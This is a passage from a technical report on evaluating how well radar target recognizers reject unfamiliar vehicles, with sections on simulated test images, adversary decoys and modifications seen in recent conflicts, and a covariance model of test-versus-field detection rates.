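Altering a vehicle's 3D model can show what causes a recognizer to reject it. A tester could render a T-72 as it is, then with fuel barrels, then with a cage over the turret, and record the novelty score each time. The simulator and background stay the same, so a change in the score comes mainly from the alteration. This comparison is hard with measured vehicles because two tanks rarely differ in just one respect. Testers can also invent vehicles with shapes that no army has built, but if the recognizer accepts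 one, they have to ask whether anyone could build it.

Testers can also build a physical object and image it with radar. MSTAR's SLICY is a machined target made of simple shapes such as flat plates, cylinders and corner reflectors. Its images come from a real radar, so a recognizer cannot reject them for looking simulated. But SLICY is not a vehicle, so a recognizer that rejects it may still fail to reject an unfamiliar personnel carrier.

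SLICY may be more useful for checking a simulator. Its shape is known precisely, so a tester can render it and compare the rejection rates for the measured and rendered versions. If angle and background match, any difference would have to come from the simulation. The difference would probably be larger for a real vehicle, because simple shapes are the easiest to simulate. Song and colleagues' simulator, for example, reproduces the theoretical peak echoes of standard reflectors to within 0.34 decibels, or about 8 percent.

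Generative models produce images without a 3D model, by imitating the images they were trained on. Song and colleagues note that this does not guarantee that shadows and echoes agree with the geometry of a scene. They compared simulated images of real places with radar images of the same places. Their simulator's images matched the radar images only when the viewing geometry was right, but the match for a generative model's images did not depend on the geometry in this way. A generated "unknown vehicle" may therefore be an image that no real object could produce. Rejecting it shows that the recognizer detects odd images, which is useful for catching sensor faults but is weak evidence that it would reject a real vehicle it had not seen before.

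Some researchers use generative models to make rendered images look more like measured ones. This could help with unknown vehicles, but those are absent from the generative model's training data, and *Robust SAR ATR on MSTAR with Deep Learning Models* cites a 2020 study in which such a model could not refine vehicle types it had not been trained on.

### Rejecting an object because it looks simulated

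All computed images are flawed test material because a recognizer trained on measured images may reject them for looking computed. Simulated vehicles have no dents or dirt, and simulated ground is often flat and empty. A high rejection rate for rendered unknowns could therefore result mostly from these differences rather than from the vehicle types being unfamiliar.

Testers can check for this by rendering library vehicles too. Suppose that a recognizer rejects vehicles at these rates, all at the same threshold:

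| | Known vehicle | Unknown vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| Measured image | 5% | not available |
| Rendered image | 60% | 90% |

Rendering alone raises the rejection rate by 55 points, from 5 to 60 percent, and the novelty of the vehicles raises it another 30, to 90 percent. By this estimate, the recognizer would reject about 35 percent of the unknown vehicles in measured images. Without the rendered known vehicles, a tester would compare 90 percent with 5 percent and attribute the full 85-point rise to novelty.

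The subtraction assumes that a new vehicle adds the same number of percentage points to the rejection rate in measured and rendered images. Other assumptions are just as plausible, and they give very different estimates for the missing cell:

| Assumed effect of a new vehicle, the same in both kinds of image | Estimated rejection of measured unknowns |
|---|---|
| Raises the novelty score by a fixed amount (scores follow bell curves of equal width) | 27% |
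| Adds 30 percentage points to the rejection rate | 35% |
| Causes rejection of three-quarters of the images that would otherwise pass | 76% |

The last assumption fits a recognizer that responds to the vehicle and to the simulated look separately. Rendering already makes it reject 60 percent of images, so a new vehicle can affect only the other 40 percent. Testers cannot tell from the three known rates which assumption is right. To find out, they need both measured and rendered images of an unknown type, such as a withheld MSTAR vehicle for which they also have a 3D model. The assumption that best fits that vehicle is a reasonable guide for one that exists only as a model.

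Rendered library vehicles also give a fairer AUROC. Under the bell-curve assumption, comparing rendered unknowns with measured library vehicles gives 0.98, but comparing them with rendered library vehicles gives only 0.77. The second comparison is fair only if the known and unknown vehicles are rendered with the same simulator, backgrounds and quality of 3D model.

### SAMPLE and its exact copies

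SAMPLE has the images for all four cells. Its public part contains 1,345 pairs of measured and simulated images. A tester could use seven of its ten types as the library, withhold the other three, and compute the rejection rate for each group in both kinds of image. SAMPLE's makers instead intended it to help researchers use simulated images to train recognizers that work on measured ones, and Flynn and colleagues used it that way.

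The makers started from 3D models built during the MSTAR program and corrected their errors. They matched each model to one particular vehicle of its type, using photographs and reports from the measurement campaign to position doors, hatches and equipment. They also copied the radar's settings. They wanted to remove every avoidable difference between the synthetic and measured images so that researchers could study the differences that remained.

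Some difference remained between the measured and simulated images. When the makers trained a network on the measured images and plotted how it represented both, the two sets for each vehicle type were mostly close together but "somewhat disjointed". *A Real-Calibrated Synthetic-First Data Engine* (2026) reports a similar partial overlap between real and synthetic optical images. According to the paper, such plots depend on the settings used to draw them, so they are better for spotting a gap than for measuring it.

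*Robust SAR ATR on MSTAR with Deep Learning Models* criticizes SAMPLE because its simulated images match the measured vehicles too closely. Outside a research program, nobody would know the position of every hatch on a vehicle before meeting it. SAMPLE's makers also shifted each measured image to line up with its simulated counterpart, which requires knowing the vehicle type in advance. When the shifts were undone and other BMP-2s and T-72s were added to the test, the best accuracy of networks trained on SAMPLE's simulated images fell from 91 to 49 percent. Randomly shifting the training images raised it only to 66 percent.

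Copying the exact vehicle could explain part of that drop. The same paper also reports an experiment without simulation, in which each network trained on a single T-72. The networks correctly named 93 percent of test images of the tank they were trained on, but only 72 percent of images of the other T-72s.

In a rejection test, exact copies make the rendered library vehicles look unusually familiar. If testers then build the unknown from a rough model found online, some of its extra novelty will come from the poor model. The four-cell check would count that part as an effect of vehicle type, because it relies on rendering affecting both groups equally. Online models can be quite inaccurate. In *Robust SAR ATR on MSTAR with Deep Learning Models*, the ZIL-131 model was 40 centimeters too long and lacked a rear bumper, and the ZSU-23/4 model had a wooden log with the properties of metal. Testers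 who have only rough models of the unknowns should use equally rough ones for the library vehicles.

### The gap depends on the network and the simulator

Simulated images are not always the ones unfamiliar to a network. *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* trained networks only on SAMPLE's simulated images, with heavy random noise added. It then measured how far other images were from the noisy ones in each network's internal representation and flagged those beyond a threshold. The images discussed below all show vehicle types the networks had learned.

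| Share of images flagged | Network A | Network B | Network C | Network D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, with noise as in training | 1.6% | 1.3% | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| Simulated, without noise | 66% | 92% | 48% | 91% |
| Measured | 30% | 30% | 16% | 32% |

The networks rated measured images as less novel than clean simulated ones, even though they had never trained on a measured image. Measured images also contain irregular backgrounds and noise, which may have made them more like the training images. The researchers had chosen the noise level that worked best on some of the measured images. A tester therefore cannot work out the size and direction of the gap for one recognizer and assume they hold for every other.

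The four networks differ only in their random starting weights, but they flag anywhere from 48 to 92 percent of the clean simulated images. Network B already flags 92 percent, so a rendered unknown could raise its rate by at most 8 points, and the four-cell check would reveal almost nothing about the vehicle. Testers can avoid this ceiling by setting a separate threshold at which the recognizer rejects, say, 5 percent of rendered library vehicles.

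The choice of simulator also affects recognition accuracy. *Combining SAR Simulators to Train ATR Models with Synthetic Data* gave identical 3D models and materials to Salsa and to MOCEM, an older French simulator. MOCEM searches the model for shapes known to give strong echoes, such as plates and corners, and calculates each echo with a formula, whereas Salsa follows rays wherever they go. Recognizers trained on MOCEM's images correctly identified 80.6 percent of measured MSTAR images, compared with 86.4 percent for those trained on Salsa's. Training on both raised this to 87.9 percent, which suggests the simulators make partly different errors.

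Testers can use those differences by rendering every vehicle, known and unknown, in both simulators. If the recognizer rejects an unknown vehicle much more often than known ones in only one simulator, the result probably depends on how that simulator draws the vehicle. Similar results in both simulators would be more reassuring, although both programs rely on similar physical approximations and may share some errors. People cannot do this check by eye, because in the paper's comparison simulated images were difficult to tell from measured ones without labels, even though the vehicles' echoes still differed.

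### The simulated house and tree

Camus and colleagues (2024) tested whether traces of insertion, such as a seam, help networks detect vehicles in large radar scenes without classifying them. They trained two of these networks on simulated vehicles inserted into measured ground. A network could succeed by learning to detect any inserted object, vehicle or not.

The researchers therefore inserted a simulated country house and a simulated tree, with 21 images of each, into ground the networks had not seen. A network that relied on signs of insertion would detect both as vehicles. They scored the networks by average precision, which combines the share of objects found with the share of detections that are correct.

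| Test images | Average precision, network 1 | Average precision, network 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated vehicles, inserted | 83% | 88% |
| Measured vehicles, inserted | 89% | 91% |
| Measured vehicles on their original ground | 98% | 85% |
| Simulated house and tree, inserted | 10% | 8% |

The few false reports came from bright points on the house. According to the paper, the last row means that the networks detected fewer than 10 percent of the objects, but average precision is not a simple detection rate. Even so, the contrast with the inserted vehicles is large. The networks also found measured vehicles on their original ground, where there were no signs of insertion to detect.

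The house and tree were simulated and inserted in the same way as the vehicles, so the networks must have responded to the objects themselves. The four-cell check makes a similar comparison between rendered unknowns and rendered known vehicles. But a house and a tree are easy to tell apart from vehicles. An invented missile launcher would be a harder test, and the result would matter more to a military user. These networks had also learned to associate simulated objects with vehicles, whereas a recognizer trained only on measured images could still reject any simulated object as unfamiliar.

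### Testing on the kind of unknowns used in training

Some developers train recognizers on artificial unknowns. *Unified Calibration-Based Failure Prediction Quantization for Automatic Target Recognition* (2025), for example, generates new classes during training so that the recognizer learns about regions outside its library. This may well improve rejection, but a test on unknowns from the same generator would be circular, because the recognizer might have learned to detect the generator's output, just as it can learn to reject an in-library confuser.

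Inkawhich avoided the most direct form of this problem by keeping all test unknowns out of the unlabeled images that taught the classifier to be uncertain. But the results still suggest that this training helped more with simulated images than with new vehicles. With 25 training images per library type, the AUROCs were:

| Unknowns | Without training on unlabeled images | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Withheld MSTAR types, measured | 0.82 | 0.84 |
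| Simulated vehicles on grass | 0.53 | 0.87 |
| Simulated vehicles on roads | 0.68 | 0.97 |

The training raised the AUROC by about 0.3 for simulated vehicles but by only 0.02 for real withheld ones. The unlabeled images included ships and CVDome, a set of simulated radar data on civilian vehicles, so the classifier may have learned to be uncertain about simulated vehicles in general. It may also have learned to be uncertain about anything not from MSTAR's radar, or the withheld types may have been too similar to the library for the training to help. Simulated vehicles were also easier to detect on roads than on grass, the background in MSTAR, so some of the score was due to the background.

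Testing the classifier on simulated images of library vehicles would help separate these explanations. If the training made the classifier reject those images too, it had probably learned to respond to the simulation or the sensor. The tank and bulldozer images that Inkawhich removed from the simulated set could provide a rough version of this test, since MSTAR contains both kinds of vehicle.

The four-cell check would miss another kind of circularity, in which the developer trains on invented vehicles shaped much like those in the test. The recognizer would then reject the test vehicles but accept rendered library vehicles, which is the pattern testers hope to see. To prevent this, testers need 3D models from a source the developer has not used, and preferably a different simulator as well. They should also include at least one measured type absent from both the library and the artificial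 unknowns. If a new training method improves rejection only for rendered objects, as nearly happened in Inkawhich's experiment, there is little reason to expect it to help with a real vehicle.

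## What adversaries field and what developers choose

Developers choose the unknown targets for a test set from the vehicles, images and 3D models available to them. An opposing army can field whatever it can build, buy, modify or fake, and it keeps making new choices after the test is over. The two selections would differ even if nobody were trying to fool the recognizer, and they differ more if the army can see which objects the recognizer gets wrong.

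### How vehicles get into a test set

To publish a test with a measured vehicle, developers have to obtain the vehicle, image it from many angles and get permission to release the data. Each step excludes some vehicles. A rival's newest tank is the hardest to obtain, and a vehicle in combat will not stay still while a radar images it from many angles. Governments are probably also least willing to release images of the vehicles that worry them most, so a secret test may contain newer types than any public one.

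A researcher who withholds an MSTAR vehicle type in 2026 is treating a design at least thirty years old as "new". ATRNet-STAR is recent, but all its vehicle types are civilian. In both datasets, the withheld types also come from the same measurement program as the training images.

Developers of optical recognizers can at least collect photographs from the web. *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing* (2026) did this to test a detector of 15 classes of military vehicle under real camouflage. The camouflaged photographs cover seven of the classes, with 93 images of vehicles under foliage, 141 under netting, and some under multispectral covers, which are meant to work against several kinds of sensor. Most were taken close up at ground level, so the vehicles remain clearly visible. A drone looking down on a tree line would have a much worse view. The test set depends on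 which vehicles people happened to photograph, and from where. It also measures whether the detector can still name familiar vehicles, not whether it rejects unfamiliar ones.

An opponent has a wider choice of targets than a developer does. It can field newly built vehicles, factory upgrades, vehicles modified by their crews, improvised conversions, decoys, and vehicles it has bought, borrowed or captured. It doesn't have to measure them or publish anything about them, and some will not exist until after the test.

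### Two opponents with the same vehicles

Novelty is incidental if an army changes its equipment for reasons unrelated to the recognizer, such as protecting tanks from drones. It is responsive if the army chooses an object because the recognizer misses or misclassifies it.

Suppose a recognizer faces two opponents that have the same five vehicle types, none of which are in its library. It rejects four of the types almost every time. It misclassifies the fifth, a missile carrier, as a civilian truck that is in the library, and its operators let civilian trucks pass.

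The unaware opponent does not know that the recognizer exists and sends out whichever vehicles are fueled, working and suited to the terrain. The observant opponent does not know about the recognizer either, but it notices that its missile carriers come back more often than its other vehicles, so it sends more of them.

A tester who captured one vehicle of each type would build the same test set for both opponents. If the tester weighted the types by how often the unaware opponent uses them, the measured unknown detection rate would be about right for that opponent but too high for the observant one. The size of the error would depend on how far the observant opponent can shift toward missile carriers.

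Suppose the developers retrain the recognizer, and it begins to reject missile carriers but accept one of the other four types. The unaware opponent keeps the same mix of vehicles, while the observant one changes its mix once it notices. Because the observant opponent's mix depends on the recognizer's errors, testers cannot specify it before the recognizer is finished, even with a complete list of what the opponent owns.

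Over a long war, the unaware opponent may come to resemble the observant one. If operators strike the vehicles that the recognizer flags, the unaware opponent loses them and keeps its missile carriers. Vehicles that the recognizer misnames then make up a growing share of the surviving fleet, although nobody chose them for that reason.

Which error helps an opponent also depends on what operators do with unknowns. If they send every unknown to an analyst, the opponent gains when the recognizer labels its vehicles as a harmless type from the library. If they ignore unknowns, the opponent gains when the recognizer rejects its vehicles. An opponent that adapts to this would raise the unknown detection rate while making the system less useful. An opponent using decoys wants the recognizer to identify them as valuable targets.

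### Improvised armor in Ukraine

Russian tanks with metal cages over their turrets first appeared shortly before the 2022 invasion of Ukraine. According to TWZ's *Bizarre turtle tank appears in Ukraine with shell covering it nearly completely*, the cages later spread to other armored vehicles and became more complex. By April 2024, some had grown into shed-like shells that covered almost the whole tank. TWZ's *New Russian 'Turtle Tank' Emerges On The Battlefield, Features Electronic Warfare System* (2024) reported three of these "turtle tanks" within about a week. The newest was larger than the earlier ones and had a jammer against drones.

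A turtle tank can be a T-72 underneath, so a recognizer's library may already contain the type. After a Ukrainian drone filmed one on April 16, 2024, Army Recognition's *New Russian turtle tank equipped with jamming system spotted in Ukraine* (2024) called it "nearly impossible to determine the exact nature of this tank". A recognizer that answered "unknown" would have done no worse than these specialists. Whether a tester should count that answer as correct depends on the scoring rule, as it does for other modified vehicles.

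Crews improvise these shells, so each may have its own shape. A developer who obtained and measured one would have no guarantee that the next would look similar. Three appeared in about a week, which is probably less time than it takes to plan a radar collection.

The unusual appearance of turtle tanks is mostly a side effect of added protection. South China Morning Post's *'Turtle tanks'* explains that both armies add improvised armor as a last defense against artillery, anti-tank missiles and especially small drones. One of the first turtle tanks had a mine plow, and a slow vehicle at the head of a column is an obvious target for drones. The likely attacker is a drone pilot watching a video feed, and the shell is meant to stop the explosive.

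Improvised protection can become standard equipment. In *Russian armoured vehicles at Victory Day Parade*, an analysis for the defense publisher Janes, Petrov (2025) observed that added protection was common on tanks and infantry fighting vehicles at Moscow's parade on May 9, 2025. A library built from pictures of Russian tanks without such protection would then be out of date even for ordinary vehicles. Nobody seems to have published how often any recognizer rejects or misnames a caged tank or a turtle tank, so these cases show that vehicles changed but not how much the changes affect recognition.

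### Decoys in Ukraine

The confusers that developers choose usually resemble targets by accident. Nobody designed the ZIL-131 truck or the D7 bulldozer, for example, to look like a T-72. Decoy makers try to imitate targets, so a decoy is likely to resemble a target more closely than most of the unknown vehicles in a test set do.

In August 2022, the Washington Post reported that Ukraine was using wooden copies of HIMARS, an American truck-mounted rocket launcher. Ukrinform's summary of the story, *Ukrainian forces using dummy HIMARS to lure Russian missiles*, says the copies could be indistinguishable from real launchers through a Russian drone's camera. A senior Ukrainian official said the copies had drawn at least ten Kalibr cruise missiles within a few weeks. That November, the Royal United Services Institute, a British defense think tank, also reported that dummy launchers had led Russian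 troops to waste ammunition (*Support for Putin's war in Russia has plunged, leaked poll reveals*, 2022).

These accounts rely partly on people with an interest in reporting success, but some evidence also comes from the other side. Forces News' *From bouncy castles to the battlefield* reports that Russia released a video of a drone striking what seemed to be an M270 rocket launcher but was a decoy designed by Victor Talanov. The designer can also learn from such a video that the decoy worked. The makers can then keep the designs that draw fire and drop the rest, which is how the observant opponent in the thought experiment chooses its vehicles.

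However, this feedback mostly reveals human errors. A decoy that fools a drone operator may also fool an optical recognizer, since both work from the same picture, but they may make different mistakes. Software might notice a missing shadow, or accept a copy that a person would easily recognize as fake. Decoys therefore count as responsive to Russian observers, and to a recognizer only to the extent that it shares those observers' errors.

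Decoy makers also try to fool more than one kind of sensor. *The Strategic Role Of Decoys In The Conflict In Ukraine* describes modern decoys that copy the heat, radar and electronic signatures of weapons as well as their appearance. It calls them indistinguishable from the originals under advanced surveillance, a strong claim given without a measured error rate. A copy can match a vehicle's outline in a photograph and still lack the plates and corners that produce the vehicle's bright points in a radar image.

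Testers would have trouble assembling a representative set of decoys. The manufacturer Inflatech alone offers inflatable copies of more than 30 types of vehicle, including the T-72, the T-80 and the Abrams, according to the Kyiv Post. That is three times as many types as MSTAR's standard test contains. Volunteers have also supplied decoys directly to Ukrainian units. When Ukrainska Pravda's *Destroy me quickly* (2024) asked the General Staff about fake weapons, the staff said the subject was too sensitive to discuss publicly. A tester can buy a commercial decoy but has no way to know which homemade ones are in the field, or in what numbers.

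### New equipment at parades in 2025 and 2026

When a vehicle appears in a parade, outsiders learn that it existed by that date. On September 3, 2025, China showed a family of tracked vehicles called the Type 100, made up of a combat support vehicle and a medium tank with an unmanned turret. Shephard Media's *New Type 100 AFVs help China leapfrog ahead of other Western concepts* calls the family "hitherto unknown" and says it was already in service. A developer relying on public information in August 2025 could not have put it in a test set, although Chinese units already had it.

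The same parade included an upgraded tank, the ZTZ-99B. The Tribune's *PLA flaunts new military tech in parade* reports that observers could not tell what had improved since the ZTZ-99A. This makes the ZTZ-99B hard to use as a near variant, because a tester would not know what to change on a 3D model of the older tank. If the improvements are all inside the hull, the two versions may look the same to any imaging sensor.

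North Korea presented new land systems alongside missiles at its own parade on October 10, 2025, according to Rahmat, Mandal and Kadidal (2025) in *Special Report*. The land systems included the Chonma-20 tank, which carries a system for shooting down incoming missiles and drones. Footage at the parade also showed the tank being deployed to units, according to the Asia Business Daily's *The Latest Main Battle Tank "Chonma-20" Unveiled by Kim Jong Un*. Here too, the vehicle had left the factory before its public debut.

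A new vehicle can be hard to reject as unknown even if it wasn't designed to fool a recognizer. Shephard Media's *New armoured vehicles appear in Vietnam's 80th anniversary parade* notes that Vietnam's new XCB-01 infantry fighting vehicle resembles the BMP-1, a Soviet vehicle from the 1960s. A recognizer with the BMP-1 in its library might misidentify the XCB-01 as a BMP-1. Vietnam intends the XCB-01 to replace its aging BMPs, so the resemblance probably comes from similar requirements and long experience with the older vehicle, rather than any wish to confuse software.

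A vehicle can be new to a country without being a new design. Myanmar first paraded the Ukrainian-designed BTR-4 on March 27, 2026, according to Army Recognition's *Myanmar presents first locally made BTR-4U armored fighting vehicles during national parade* (2026). A month later, Togo paraded five Russian Tigr-M armored cars for the first time, as Binnie (2026) reports in *Togo parades new Tigr-M armoured vehicles*. A recognizer's library may already include both types if it is broad. If its developers included only the vehicles they expected in one of these countries, the newly paraded type would be an unknown target.

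No published rejection rates seem to exist for the Type 100, the Chonma-20 or the XCB-01. Ground-level daylight photographs of clean vehicles at parades and arms fairs would not be enough to predict those rates for radar or infrared.

### Decoys in the 2026 fighting over Iran

By early April 2026, the Pentagon said it had struck 11,000 targets in five weeks of war with Iran. Daily News Egypt's *Iran rehabilitates missile sites within hours of strikes, US intelligence says* reports that US officials did not know how many of the destroyed launch sites were dummies. The Week's *Iran repairs bombed missile launchers, silos in just hours* (2026) and i24NEWS's *Iran retains significant missile capability despite weeks of US-led strikes* describe the same problem, but all three articles draw on one New York Times report, so they do not confirm each other.

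Because of this uncertainty, even the attackers could not calculate a misnaming rate. They would have needed to know how many dummies they had examined and how many of those they had mistaken for launchers. They could not estimate the number of dummies by subtraction, because their prewar figures for real launchers were imprecise.

Besides using decoys, Iran kept launchers in caves and bunkers and dug them out after strikes. A real launcher's survival in a bunker does not mean a recognizer misidentified it. By mid-May, classified US assessments held that Iran retained about 70 percent of its prewar missile stockpile and had rebuilt 30 of 33 missile sites along the Strait of Hormuz, according to Small Wars Journal's *Intel Suggests Iran's Missiles Aren't Gone* (2026).

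IMV Europe's *US Department of War uses AI vision in Operation Epic Fury* reports that the United States used computer vision in this campaign through its Project Maven. It is unclear whether Maven mistook dummies for launchers, because people may have chosen those targets from other information and nobody seems to have published the software's results on decoys.

Iran also disguised missile launchers as trucks, much like the missile carrier in the thought experiment. Militarnyi's *U.S. Destroys Iranian Missile Launchers Disguised as Trucks* reports that US Central Command released video of its forces tracking and destroying some of these launchers. The video shows that the disguise could fail, but not how often, because a launcher that everyone took for a truck would not be in it.

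A widely shared satellite picture of a bomb crater in an aircraft painted on the ground, which appeared on Telegram on March 5, 2026, was fake. In *Image of Painted Iranian Aircraft Strike Was Created Using AI*, Manojlović (2026) collects evidence from several fact-checkers that an image generator made it, including an invisible watermark from one of Google's models. Manojlović adds that some viewers guessed a helicopter in an Israeli strike video was a decoy, but there was no official confirmation. Developers who gather decoy images from the web could easily include such a picture in a test set and end up testing how their recognizer handles generated images.

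American forces used decoys too. Wreckage found in Iran is the clearest evidence so far that they flew the ADM-160, a small air-launched decoy, as Newdick and Rogoway (2026) report in *ADM-160 Miniature Air Launched Decoy Wreckage A Reminder Of Ongoing Spying*. If an Iranian developer built a recognizer, the United States would choose which unknown targets it faced.

### Tires on aircraft wings

The clearest public link between a battlefield modification and recognition software concerns Russian aircraft with tires laid on their wings. At a September 13, 2024 event, transcribed in CSIS's *AI and Advanced Technologies in the Fight* (2024), US Central Command's technology chief, Schuyler Moore, described a model used to detect a plane from above. TWZ's *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers* quotes Moore as saying that with tires on the wings,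 "a lot of computer vision models have difficulty identifying that that's a plane".

If Russian crews put the tires there to confuse image-matching missiles, this is responsive novelty in a broad sense, because they chose a change they expected software to fail on. No public evidence shows that they had watched a particular recognizer and picked tires because of its mistakes. Moore's remark also describes an effect on models, which doesn't prove the crews' motive.

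The remark comes from an official with access to such systems, so it is better evidence than outside speculation. But the official said "a lot" of models had "difficulty" without specifying how many failed, how often, or whether they missed the aircraft entirely or gave it the wrong name.

The example also falls outside the usual unknown-target test. Putting tires on a bomber doesn't change its type, so if the library contains that type, rejecting the bomber is normally a false rejection. An opponent can therefore raise the false rejection rate above the test's estimate, even if the recognizer detects unknown types as well as before.

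### What limits an opponent's choices

The changes to armor in Ukraine largely have nothing to do with recognizers, which makes the tester's job easier. The cages on tanks keep changing, but in response to drones rather than to the errors of a particular network. A tester with enough recent images could therefore sample them and get a fair estimate of a recognizer's performance on the vehicles now in use. An object can still be hard to reject whatever its designers intended, as with the XCB-01, which resembles a BMP-1.

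Physics, cost and logistics also limit what adversaries can field. A tank still has to move, aim its gun and let its crew out, and a decoy has to reach the front and survive the weather. Lowy Institute's *The truth about Russia's turtle tanks* calls the turtle tank "very specific to this conflict" and unlikely to appear in other wars. If so, a developer preparing for a different opponent could reasonably leave it out. Leaving out the cages is harder to justify, because any army that expects small drones has a reason to want something like them.

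A change that fools a recognizer in one situation may fail in another. In *EVD4UAV*, Sun, Guo and colleagues (2024) assembled 6,284 drone images containing 90,886 vehicles, taken from heights of 50, 70 and 90 meters. They tested three published methods of computing patches (patterns that make a detector miss a vehicle) against three detectors. None of the methods worked reliably across heights. An adversary seldom controls the weather or the height and angle from which a sensor sees its vehicles, so it cannot count on a pattern that works only in some conditions.

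This evidence covers only three methods and ordinary camera images, and it measures whether a detector finds a vehicle at all, not whether a recognizer rejects an unknown type. The observant opponent in the thought experiment also only has to use more of the vehicles that already do well, without any special pattern, and it can judge them over many outings in whatever conditions occur.

Intelligence services can foresee some new equipment. Mandal reports in *Vietnam displays XCB-01 infantry fighting vehicle* that the XCB-01 took part in a parade rehearsal on July 17, 2025, more than six weeks before the parade. Myanmar's BTR-4s go back to a joint venture agreed in 2018, and Russia's president ratified a military cooperation agreement with Togo six months before the Tigr-Ms appeared there. Manufacturers also advertise new vehicles. Russia showed its BTR-22 to foreign buyers at a Riyadh arms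 fair, according to Shephard Media's *World Defense Show 2026* (2026). A tester with good photographs could start building a 3D model of such a vehicle long before it appears in the field.

But public displays are incomplete and can stop. Russia left military equipment out of its Moscow parade in May 2026, as RUSI's *In Russian military parade meant to project power, analysts see 'real vulnerability'* (2026) discusses. State television instead included footage of weapons in its broadcast, with a rare view of the Giantsint K howitzer, which Russia had first shown in 2019. According to Janes (2026), the narration misidentified an S-350 air defense system, so a developer who relied on it to label images from the broadcast would have mislabeled that system.

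Even perfect intelligence about equipment would cover only what an opponent owns. The two opponents in the thought experiment own the same vehicles, so a tester could tell them apart only by learning how each decides which ones to send.

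## How the choice of unknowns inflates measured detection

Which vehicles an opponent sends affects the unknown detection rate only if the recognizer rejects some unknowns more reliably than others. The argument that developer-chosen unknowns make a recognizer look better than it will be in the field has three premises:

1. The unknown detection rate varies between kinds of unknown.
2. Developers tend to choose kinds that recognizers detect easily.
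3. Adversaries do not share that tendency.

If all three premises hold, the average detection rate is higher in the test than in the field. The premise about adversaries can hold even if the opponent knows nothing about the recognizer.

### The gap as a covariance

Let u be a kind of unknown target and d(u) the recognizer's detection rate for that kind at a fixed threshold. Let q(u) be its share of the unknowns in the test and p(u) its share of the unknowns in the field. Then

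test rate = Σ q(u) d(u)

field rate = Σ p(u) d(u)

Now let w(u) = p(u) / q(u), so that w = 6 means a kind is six times as common in the field as in the test. If the test includes every kind that the opponent fields, the average of w over the test set is Σ q(u) w(u) = Σ p(u) = 1. The gap is then

field rate − test rate = Σ q(u) w(u) d(u) − 1 × Σ q(u) d(u) = Cov(w, d)

This is the covariance of w and d over the test set. It is negative when the recognizer tends to miss the kinds that the test underrepresents. An invented example shows how large it can get.

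| Kind of unknown | Detection rate d | Test share q | Field share p | w |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Far | 98% | 60% | 10% | 0.17 |
| Middling | 85% | 30% | 30% | 1 |
| Near | 45% | 10% | 60% | 6 |

The test rate is 0.6 × 98 + 0.3 × 85 + 0.1 × 45 = 88.8 percent, and the field rate is 0.1 × 98 + 0.3 × 85 + 0.6 × 45 = 62.3 percent. The same recognizer, at the same threshold, gives library names to 38 of every 100 unknowns in the field, compared with 11 in the test.

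The covariance of w and d equals their correlation, −0.99, multiplied by their standard deviations, 1.71 and 0.157, which gives about −0.265, or −26.5 percentage points. If the recognizer detected all three kinds equally well, the standard deviation of d would be zero and the mix would not matter. The field rate cannot fall below 45 percent, the lowest rate in the table, which an opponent would reach by sending only near unknowns.

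The AUROC for a mixed set of unknowns is likewise the average of the AUROCs for each kind, weighted by that kind's share of the set, so a developer can raise it by adding easy unknowns.

The formula assumes that d(u) is the same in the test and in the field. A personnel carrier on open grass and the same carrier under netting may have very different detection rates, so they have to count as two kinds. Dividing the unknowns more finely makes the assumption safer, but also makes the test more likely to lack some of the kinds found in the field.

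### When the test lacks a fielded kind

For a kind that is missing from the test, q is zero and w has no value. Suppose that missing kinds make up a share m of the fielded unknowns, and that the recognizer detects them at an average rate d_missing. The formula then becomes

field rate − test rate = Cov(w, d) + m × (d_missing − test rate)

The test does not measure d_missing, which could be anywhere from 0 to 100 percent. Suppose a new kind of decoy makes up 20 percent of the fielded unknowns in the example, and the other 80 percent keep the proportions in the table. Those 80 percent contribute 0.8 × 62.3 = 49.8 points to the field rate, and the decoys add between 0 and 20. The field rate is therefore between about 50 and 70 percent, and more images of the three tested kinds would not narrow that range.

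If a test includes every kind of unknown target but in the wrong proportions, anyone with the detection rate for each kind can recalculate the average for a different mix without repeating the test. They still have to estimate how common each kind is in the field. They cannot recalculate the average if the test left out a kind found in the field, or if the developer published only a single average.

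### Near and far unknowns in recent benchmarks

There is good evidence that detection varies between unknowns, though not always according to how different the objects look to a person. *A Systematic Comparison of Training Objectives for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Image Classification* (Genç, Özdemir and Akbaş, 2026) used OpenOOD, a standard benchmark that sorts sets of unknown photographs into near and far. For the library CIFAR-10, the near unknowns are other small photographs of objects, and the far ones include handwritten digits, house numbers and textures.

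The table shows average AUROCs over five networks trained in the usual way. The last two columns convert these AUROCs to estimated unknown detection rates at a 5 percent false rejection rate, assuming that novelty scores follow bell curves of equal width.

| Library | AUROC, far | AUROC, near | Implied detection, far | Implied detection, near |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-200 | 0.912 | 0.835 | 60% | 40% |
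| CIFAR-10 | 0.910 | 0.882 | 60% | 51% |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.805 | 0.809 | 33% | 34% |

For ImageNet-200, a difference of less than 8 points in AUROC corresponds to about 20 points in the detection rate. A developer who tested only on the far sets would overestimate the detection rate by that much if an adversary fielded only near ones. For CIFAR-100 there would be no overestimate, because digits and textures were about as hard for the networks to reject as other objects.

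The same conversion turns Inkawhich's radar AUROCs of 0.97 for simulated vehicles on roads and 0.84 for withheld MSTAR types into detection rates of about 84 and 41 percent. These figures indicate only the rough size of the difference, because real novelty scores seldom follow the curves that the conversion assumes.

In all these tests, the object has already been found and cut out of the scene. *FindMeIfYouCan* (Montoya, Gomez-Villa and colleagues, 2025) tested object detectors, which must first find objects in a whole photograph. It sorted the unknowns into near, far and farther, and removed images that contained known objects. The detectors mistook near unknowns for known objects more often than the others, as the usual view predicts. But they also correctly found and flagged about 14 percent of the near unknowns, compared with 3 to 9 percent of the farther ones. They missed most of the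 unknowns altogether.

The comparison is imperfect because the farther unknowns were paired with detectors that had a different library, made up of road scenes. But near unknowns were also easier to find than far ones for detectors with the same library. Montoya and colleagues suggest that a detector finds an object more easily if it resembles something in the training data.

A military recognizer with a prescreener could have the same problem. Its classifier might easily reject a strangely shaped vehicle as unknown, but the prescreener might never pass that vehicle on. A test on ready-made chips would count the vehicle as an easy unknown, although the complete system would miss it.

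The AUROC can hide such misses. In the benchmark that Montoya and colleagues set out to improve, one detector detected nothing in 59 percent of the images in one unknown set. Researchers had calculated the AUROC from the detections in the remaining images, so missed objects did not lower it.

### Whether developers choose the easier unknowns

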